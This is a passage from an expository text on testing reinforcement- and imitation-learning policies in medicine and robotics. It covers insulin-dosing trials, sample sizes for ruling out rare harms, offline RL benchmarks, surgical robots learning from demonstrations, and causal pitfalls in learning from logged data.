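SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much patients differ. Ying and colleagues expected it to be 12 points, so they needed 63 patients in each group, or about 140 in total, allowing for a tenth to drop out. A trial of the OVISS rule for vasopressin would need about 3,000 patients, because the outcome it would measure is death. This is one reason insulin is easier to test than sepsis treatment.

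| | iNCDSS | Senior doctors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time in range (70–180 mg/dL) | 76.4% | 73.6% |
| Time at 181–250 mg/dL | 15.7% | 18.2% |
| Time above 250 mg/dL | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Time at 54–70 mg/dL | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| Median daily insulin | 27.2 units | 30.2 units |

Time in range was an estimated 2.7 percentage points higher with iNCDSS, with an interval from −2.7 to 8.0, so the program passed. That interval is equivalent to between 39 fewer and 115 more minutes in range each day. Because it includes zero, the trial does not show that iNCDSS was better. The lower insulin dose is not evidence of an advantage either, since the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the patients' starting doses.

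Patients varied more than expected, with a standard deviation of nearly 17 points. With that much variation, a program exactly as good as the doctors had only about a 60% chance of passing, so it could fail a repeat of the trial.

The comparison was demanding in that most hospital patients do not have a senior diabetes specialist choosing their insulin. But the three specialists had co-written the paper and knew which group they were treating. The trial also excluded patients with severe infections, severe heart or kidney disease, or surgery during their stay, whose glucose is often harder to control. Five days of good glucose readings cannot show whether patients will have less damage to their eyes or kidneys years later.

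### What the doctors' review changes

Doctors adopted 752 of iNCDSS's 760 recommendations, but the trial still tested the program and the doctors together. Zhao calls this combination a joint policy, which can be better or worse than the program alone.

The eight rejected recommendations hardly affect the average result. With 75 patients and five days each, the iNCDSS group had about 375 days of treatment. If each rejected dose had been given and had reduced a patient's time in range by half a day, average time in range would have fallen by 8 × 50/375, or 1.1 percentage points. The lower end of the interval would then be about −3.8, still above the margin of −6.

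The same eight recommendations could greatly change the rate of severe harm. If two of them would have caused dangerously low blood sugar, the program alone would have seriously harmed two of 75 patients, or nearly 3%, whereas the trial recorded no such case. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence about the program's average effect on glucose but much weaker evidence that it would be safe without a doctor.

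A high adoption rate does not show that the doctors' checks worked. Suppose ten of 1,000 recommended doses are dangerous. A doctor who rejects only those ten has an adoption rate of 99%, and so does a doctor who rejects ten harmless doses and gives all the dangerous ones. People who rely on an automated system often check it less carefully over time, which is called *automation bias*. Researchers could test for this by adding a few deliberately wrong doses to simulated cases and counting how many the doctors notice.

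Leaving out patients whose doctors rejected the program's advice would remove the cases in which the program was most likely to be wrong. Ying and colleagues avoided this by analysing patients in their assigned groups, whatever their doctors then did.

The protection also depends on who checks the doses. The iNCDSS trial took place on specialist diabetes wards, where doctors adjust insulin every day. A surgeon or a junior doctor elsewhere might not recognise a dangerous dose. Shanghai Zhongshan Hospital's *Artificial Intelligence-assisted Insulin System in Type 2 Diabetes in General Wards* is a registered randomized trial outside specialist wards. It is designed to compare an AI dosing system with doctors' own adjustments in 140 patients.

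### Policies that act without approval

A doctor can review an insulin dose once a day but cannot approve every adjustment of a device that responds continuously, as a deep brain stimulator can. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain, and an implanted generator sends pulses through them to reduce the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Conventional stimulators keep the pulse strength constant until a clinician changes it.

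Gao and colleagues (2023) trained controllers offline to adjust brain stimulation automatically, then tested them in patients. Theirs was one of the three prospective tests that Frost and colleagues found. Their data already came at regular intervals, so they avoided the errors that time blocks cause. Brain stimulation suits cautious testing because staff can limit its strength in advance and quickly return to the usual setting. Many side effects of excessive stimulation then fade, whereas nobody can remove insulin once it is injected.

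In the third prospective test, Fan and colleagues (2026) used Q-learning in a digital treatment for men who leak urine after prostate surgery. It was a pilot feasibility study, a type meant mainly to check whether patients can and will use a treatment. Many men regain bladder control in the months after surgery anyway, so only a comparison group could show whether the program helped.

Some insulin systems also act without a doctor approving each dose. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, found seven randomized trials of AI systems for insulin, including the iNCDSS trial. They report no increase in severe low blood sugar, but describe the trials as small and short. Their definition of AI includes many methods besides reinforcement learning, so the trials provide little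 evidence about reinforcement learning itself.

One of the seven trials tested AIDANET, which controls an insulin pump with a small neural network that imitates an older control algorithm, much as behavioural cloning imitates doctors. Engineers can check this imitation far more thoroughly than imitation of doctors, because they can run the old algorithm on any situation and compare the doses. In 99% of cases, the doses differed by less than 0.032 units of insulin. Six adults with type 1 diabetes then used the system for a week in their daily lives. Their glucose was in range 68% of the time when they did not tell the system about meals. With only six people, the trial could show that the system was workable but not how it compares with other pumps.

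*Artificial intelligence in glycemic management for diabetes* describes another randomized trial, in which a voice assistant on its own managed long-acting insulin for adults with type 2 diabetes. Long-acting insulin changes glucose slowly, so there is more time to notice a mistake than with a vasopressor. The decision to let a program act alone therefore depends on the task as well as the program.

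### How many patients it takes to rule out a rare harm

No patient in the iNCDSS trial had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that can occur when the body has too little insulin. But a small trial can easily miss a rare harm. If each patient has a risk p, the chance that none of n patients is harmed is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the program, under the doctors' review, seriously harmed 4% of patients, a trial of 75 patients would still have about a 5% chance (0.96⁷⁵) of recording no serious harm.

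The *rule of three* is a quick way to calculate this. If none of n patients has the event, researchers can be 95% confident that the risk is no higher than about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Patients, none of them harmed | Highest risk consistent with the result |
|---|---:|
| 16, as in the RL-DITR trial | 17% |
| 75, as in the iNCDSS group | 4% |
| 300 | 1% |
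| 3,000 | 0.1% |

(For 16 patients the rule gives 19%, which is slightly too high. The table gives the exact figure.)

Showing that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 patients if none are harmed, or about 4,700 if one is. These limits apply only to the period studied, which was five days in the iNCDSS trial. A risk of 1 in 1,000 over five days could become substantial for someone who uses the program for years.

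Comparing the program with doctors is harder still. None of the 74 patients in the senior doctors' group had a severe event either, so the risk in each group could be anywhere from zero to about 4%. If 1 patient in 1,000 had a severe event under doctors and 2 in 1,000 did under the program, a randomized trial would need about 23,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

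Ying and colleagues took about 11 months to enrol 75 patients in the iNCDSS group. At that pace, enrolling even 3,000 would take almost 37 years. A trial with many hospitals could be much faster, but evidence about rare harms will often have to come from monitoring after launch. Hospitals can strengthen that evidence by introducing a program to wards in random order, so that the wards still waiting provide a fair comparison.

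## What carries over between medicine, robotics and games

Researchers have moved methods between games, robotics and medicine in several directions. A method that works in one field can fail in another if it relies on conditions that are missing there:

| Condition | Games | Robotics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed state | Complete in chess, partial in StarCraft | Complete in a simulator, partial on the machine | Partial, and records omit some of what doctors saw |
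| Known rules | Yes | Mostly, but not for soft materials or complicated contact | Rarely, with blood glucose as a partial exception |
| Repeating an episode | At once | Usually within minutes, unless something broke | Impossible with the same patient |
| Time until the outcome | Seconds to hours | Seconds to minutes | Minutes for blood pressure, days to years for survival |
| Who bears an error | Nobody | The owner, sometimes bystanders | The patient |
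| Testing a policy the same day | Thousands of runs | Dozens of runs | No, because it takes an approved trial |

Some problems don't fit their column well. For example, a surgical robot operates on a patient, but its operator can see within seconds whether a clip is in the right place.

### Offline algorithms from simulated robots

CQL and IQL were originally tested largely on D4RL, a collection of datasets that Justin Fu and colleagues published in 2020. Most of its tasks involve simulated robots such as Hopper. Like RL Unplugged, it includes data from agents that were still learning, which contain far more unusual actions than hospital records do.

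*NeoRL* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is a more realistic test. Its 52 simulated tasks include controlling robots and industrial plants, trading shares and managing the electricity use of buildings, but none is medical. The data come from policies that scored about 25%, 50% or 75% of what an expert would and usually took the same action in the same state. The researchers argue that real organisations are similarly consistent because experimenting costs money or puts their systems at risk.

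Six offline algorithms failed to beat imitation in 152 of 312 comparisons. Only CQL was clearly better overall, and only when the researchers chose its settings by running the policies in the simulator. When they used off-policy evaluation instead, imitation did better than CQL. The table shows average ranks among ten policies and algorithms, where 1 is the best:

| How the researchers chose among trained policies | Imitation | CQL |
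|---|---:|---:|
| Running them in the simulator | 5.04 | 2.19 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 3.33 | 4.35 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 3.77 | 4.60 |

CQL usually produced a good policy, but the evaluation methods could not reliably identify it. Imitation has less of this problem because all its policies resemble the one that produced the data, so choosing a poor one makes little difference.

The algorithms also improved less on the behaviour policy with NeoRL's cautious data than with D4RL's. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, CQL gained 14 points with NeoRL's data and 64 with D4RL's, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. The gain was larger with D4RL's data in 10 of 12 such comparisons. Qin and colleagues took the D4RL scores from earlier papers, and the datasets differ in other ways, so cautious data collection may not explain the whole difference.

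CQL therefore did well when it had varied data and a simulator for choosing its settings, and hospitals usually have neither. The results from EpiCare's simulated diseases and AlphaStar Unplugged's human games also suggest that success on varied data does not reliably predict success on records of competent decisions. Medical researchers can still use these algorithms for narrower problems, as PROP-RL did with its single daily decision about diuretics.

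### Training on many virtual patients

Domain randomization can be applied to medicine by varying the virtual patient. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers blood glucose by between 25 and 50 mg/dL, and a patient at 200 should come down to about 100. A policy that must be safe for every patient in that range first gives two units. If glucose falls by only 50, this shows that the patient needs more insulin, and the policy can give another two units.

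The method protects only patients who fall within the simulated range. If a unit of insulin lowers glucose by 80 mg/dL in someone who has just exercised, the same cautious two-unit first dose takes them from 200 to 40 mg/dL, which is dangerously low.

In *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Taiyu Zhu and colleagues (2021) trained a general policy in the UVA/Padova simulator, then continued training it for each virtual patient. Compared with a standard insulin treatment, time in the target glucose range rose from 77.6% to 80.9% in virtual adults and from 55.5% to 65.9% in virtual adolescents. These figures measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the additional training for each patient contributed. That training also took place in the simulator, where further practice is harmless.

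In *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (2014), Brett Moore and colleagues trained a program on simulated patients to control the infusion of propofol, a drug that makes patients unconscious, then tested it on healthy volunteers. It kept them closer to the intended depth of anaesthesia than other automatic controllers had in published results, though the study had no comparison group. Conditions were unusually good for moving from simulation to people, because propofol acts within minutes, a monitor continuously estimates its effect from the brain's electrical activity, and the effect wears off soon after the infusion stops.

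Results from simulated sepsis patients are more dramatic but much less well supported. *Precision Medicine as a Control Problem* (Brenden Petersen and colleagues, 2018) used a computer model of the immune system to train a program to raise or lower several cytokines, the molecules immune cells use to signal to each other. In 500 randomly chosen kinds of virtual patient, the program reduced average mortality from 49% to 0.8%. Drugs that block single cytokines had already shown little or no benefit in trials with thousands of sepsis patients. Those trials did not test the program's combinations, but they are a good reason to doubt that the model describes human sepsis well enough to support such a result.

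### Robots that learn surgery

Surgical robots bring several of robotics' advantages to medicine. How a rigid instrument moves is well understood, a camera records most of what the surgeon does, and researchers can practise on organs removed from animals.

In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci surgical robot to carry out part of a gallbladder removal. The robot has to place three clips on the duct that carries bile and three on the artery that supplies the gallbladder, then cut each between the clips. One policy uses the camera images to generate instructions in words, such as to move the left gripper closer, and another turns each instruction into movements. When the robot misses its target, the first policy can issue a correction.

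The robot completed the procedure without human help on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, none of which it had seen in training. This is a strong result because every task in the procedure has to succeed. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divides the procedure into 17 tasks. If each succeeded independently 99% of the time, the robot would complete all 17 in only 84% of operations.

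The robot's eight successes on pig organs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 31%. Surgeons damage the main bile duct in roughly three of every 1,000 gallbladder removals, and it would take about 1,000 operations without such an injury to show that a robot was no worse. The pig organs also did not bleed or move with breathing.

The robot learned by imitation from about 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders. Hansen and colleagues collected so many by using clips that did not lock and leaving the scissors slightly open, so they could repeat a step many times on the same tissue before making the real cut. They also deliberately put the instruments in the wrong place and recorded how to recover. These methods gave them repeated attempts from the same starting point and plenty of examples of mistakes, both of which hospital records lack.

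The researchers also made the problem easier by separating the tubes from the surrounding tissue before recording and excluding about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy. A surgeon who finds unusual anatomy during an operation, such as an artery that crosses the duct, still has to deal with it.

### From plastic organs to living tissue

In a follow-up study, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SurgVIL*, trained robots on a *phantom*, an artificial organ for practice. One policy learned to cut the correct tube by imitating 700 demonstrations on the phantom. Another learned from the same demonstrations and 700 videos of the task on real pig tissue. The table gives the number of successes in 20 attempts:

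| Training data | Phantom | Normal pig tissue | Abnormal pig tissue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Phantom only | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| Phantom and videos | 17 | 14 | 10 |

The videos closed most of the gap on normal tissue, but the robot still failed half the time on abnormal tissue, where the tubes had changed places or were not fully exposed. More phantom practice would probably not have helped. In a separate test, where the robot had to pick up a needle from pig liver, doubling the number of phantom demonstrations reduced successes from one in 20 attempts to none, while adding videos raised them to ten.

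A video does not record the robot's commands, so the researchers estimated the instrument's movements from the images. When they replaced these estimates with zeros, the robot picked up the needle only twice in 20 attempts. The robot therefore needed to learn what surgeons did as well as what real tissue looks like.

Confounding is less of a problem in surgical videos than in drug records, because the surgeon works mainly from the same image that the video stores. Some information is still missing, such as how firmly the tissue resists the instrument.

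In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) attached sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded a surgeon removing the appendix of four live rabbits, which gave them 849 usable demonstrations. A robot trained on these recordings completed the operation in three of four other rabbits. In the fourth, a safety mechanism stopped the robot's arm before the policy could act, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four survived the following week.

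The surgeon still did much of the work, placing the instruments and telling the robot when to move to the next stage, and could take over at any moment. The policy controlled the instruments for 15 to 34 seconds in each successful operation. A program meant to recognise the stage from video agreed with the surgeon only a quarter of the time.

Yee and colleagues found that training a policy first on dead rabbits made little difference once they had enough demonstrations from live ones. They conclude that a policy for live tissue has to be trained on live tissue, but their evidence does not fully support this because they did not test a policy trained only on dead rabbits in a live animal.

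Simulator-trained policies have also operated in a live animal. According to the Chinese University of Hong Kong, its researchers trained a policy in a surgical simulator and used it on a real robot without further training. The robot held tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed clips. Cutting is harder to transfer from simulation because soft tissue deforms as the blade moves through it. *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot* describes an earlier policy that cut well in simulation, but the real robot sometimes became entangled or deformed the material.

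### The same timing error in an operating room

The rabbit study also gives unusually clear evidence about judging policies from recorded data. Before operating on live animals, Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in a simulator built from images of a rabbit's organs. They measured how accurately each design predicted the surgeon's recorded movements and how it behaved when it controlled the simulated instruments.

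The more accurate designs were often more dangerous. As the researchers let training change more layers of the image-processing network, its prediction error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of attempts in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry point rose from 6% to 69%.

Timing errors were just as hard to detect from predictions. One sensor reported an instrument's depth about a third of a second later than another reported its angle. A policy trained on data corrected for the delay lifted the appendix safely in 81% of simulated attempts, compared with 19% for a policy trained on the uncorrected data. Yet the second policy had the lower prediction error. *Off by a beat* found a timing error in sepsis records that was similarly hard to detect.

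This lesson carries over well because it does not depend on the kind of patient or machine. Anyone who learns a policy from recorded decisions should check when each measurement was taken and should not choose a policy by how well it predicts those decisions. The surgeons' solution, which was to run every design in a simulator, doesn't carry over. Even with the simulator, the researchers tried only the winning design on the real robot, so nobody knows whether the simulator ranked the others correctly.

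### Blinded trials for robots

Robotics has also borrowed blinding from medicine. In many clinical trials, the people who judge the results don't know which treatment each patient received. Robot researchers have often tested each policy a few times while knowing which one was theirs. This can bias the results, because a person has to set out the objects and decide whether a clumsy attempt counts as a success.

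In 2025, the Toyota Research Institute published a much more careful study, *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. It tested whether a robot learns a new task better if its policy has already trained on many others. The researchers ran the policies in random order, and the robots' operators did not know which one they were testing. After 1,800 attempts on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation, the researchers found that prior training reduced the data needed for a new task by a factor of three to five.

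The number of attempts matters as much as the blinding. If two policies each succeed about half the time, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 44 percentage points with ten attempts each, and still about 20 points with 50 each. By this standard, the improvement in *SurgVIL* from 3 to 14 successes in 20 is convincing, but many smaller differences in robotics papers are not.

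Random assignment is easier with robots than with patients, because engineers don't need consent or equipoise (uncertainty about which option is better) when a failure, such as spilling water, is harmless. Blinding is also easier, since a robot's operator often cannot tell which policy is running, whereas the doctors in the iNCDSS trial knew which patients' doses they were setting themselves.

Yee and colleagues borrowed another practice from clinical trials by setting their pass marks in advance, which prevents researchers from lowering the standard after seeing the result. For instance, before a policy could operate on a live rabbit, its rate of switching on the cutting current at the wrong time had to be below 5% on recorded operations, and it was 1.9%.

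### Causal methods for logged data

Statisticians such as James Robins and Andrea Rotnitzky developed doubly robust estimation in the 1990s, largely for medical studies with incomplete data. Machine learning researchers later adopted it, and Jiang and Li extended it to sequences of decisions. The method can work better outside medicine because a program that plays a game or controls a robot can record the exact probability of each action it takes.

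Causal reasoning also explains a common failure of imitation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, 2019) describes a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A program that imitates the driver can learn to brake when the light is on, because the two nearly always coincide in the recordings. It then fails to brake for a pedestrian, since the light comes on only after braking has begun. In Atari games, showing the previous move on the screen made imitation worse, although it gave the program more information.

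When Yee and colleagues' policy took as input whether the instrument's jaws were open, it learned to keep closing them simply because they were already closing. They avoided this error by leaving that input out. A treatment policy that uses the previous dose as an input can similarly learn to repeat it, whatever the patient's condition.

Knowing the cause of the problem is not always enough to fix it. De Haan and colleagues trained policies that relied on different pieces of information, but the recordings alone were not enough to identify the right one. To find it, they let the policies play a few games or asked an expert. A hospital can ask an expert, but it cannot ethically try out policies on patients to see which one works.

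### Will better patient models close the gap?

The best argument for patient models is that they don't have to be exact. OpenAI's robot hand handled a real cube after training on many inaccurate simulated ones, and Swift's engineers needed only about 50 seconds of real flight to correct their simulator. Hospitals collect far more data than that, and past randomized trials show what happened when doctors deliberately changed a treatment. The agent Dreamer 4 also learned useful skills inside a model built from records.

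A patient model could help researchers decide which treatment policies to test in trials, even if nobody trusted it to choose a treatment. Suppose that one in ten proposed policies is better than current care. Without a model, researchers would need about ten trials to find one. If screening with a model keeps 80% of the good policies and 20% of the others, then out of 100 proposals, 8 good ones and 18 others would pass, and nearly one trial in three would succeed. Even a model with these error rates would save years of work and spare many patients from useless experiments. But the calculation fails if researchers develop and test the policies in the same model, as *EHR-MPC* did, or in two models with the same confounding.

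A deeper objection is that randomization varies the numbers in a model but cannot add a mechanism the model lacks. Engineers who don't know a cube's friction can simulate a wide range of values, because they know that friction exists and how it acts. Nobody knows everything that determines whether a sepsis patient given fluid will survive, so nobody can choose a range certain to include the truth. Zhao warns that allowing for the worst case gives false comfort if the actual change falls outside the range considered.

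Correcting a model of patients is also slower than correcting a model of a drone. Zhao points out that a model has to be accurate in the conditions patients reach under the new policy, and those conditions may be rare under existing care. Swift's engineers could fly the drone to collect the missing data, but doctors would need the kind of trial the model was meant to replace. The results may not transfer to another hospital if it has different staff or records its treatments differently.

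The objections are strongest for treatments judged mainly by survival weeks later. They are much weaker for insulin and anaesthesia, where doctors can soon compare the effect with the model's prediction and correct the model for that patient, so better models will probably help with these treatments first. In sepsis, more detailed records would improve predictions of how blood pressure responds to a vasopressor long before they could show which dose saves lives.
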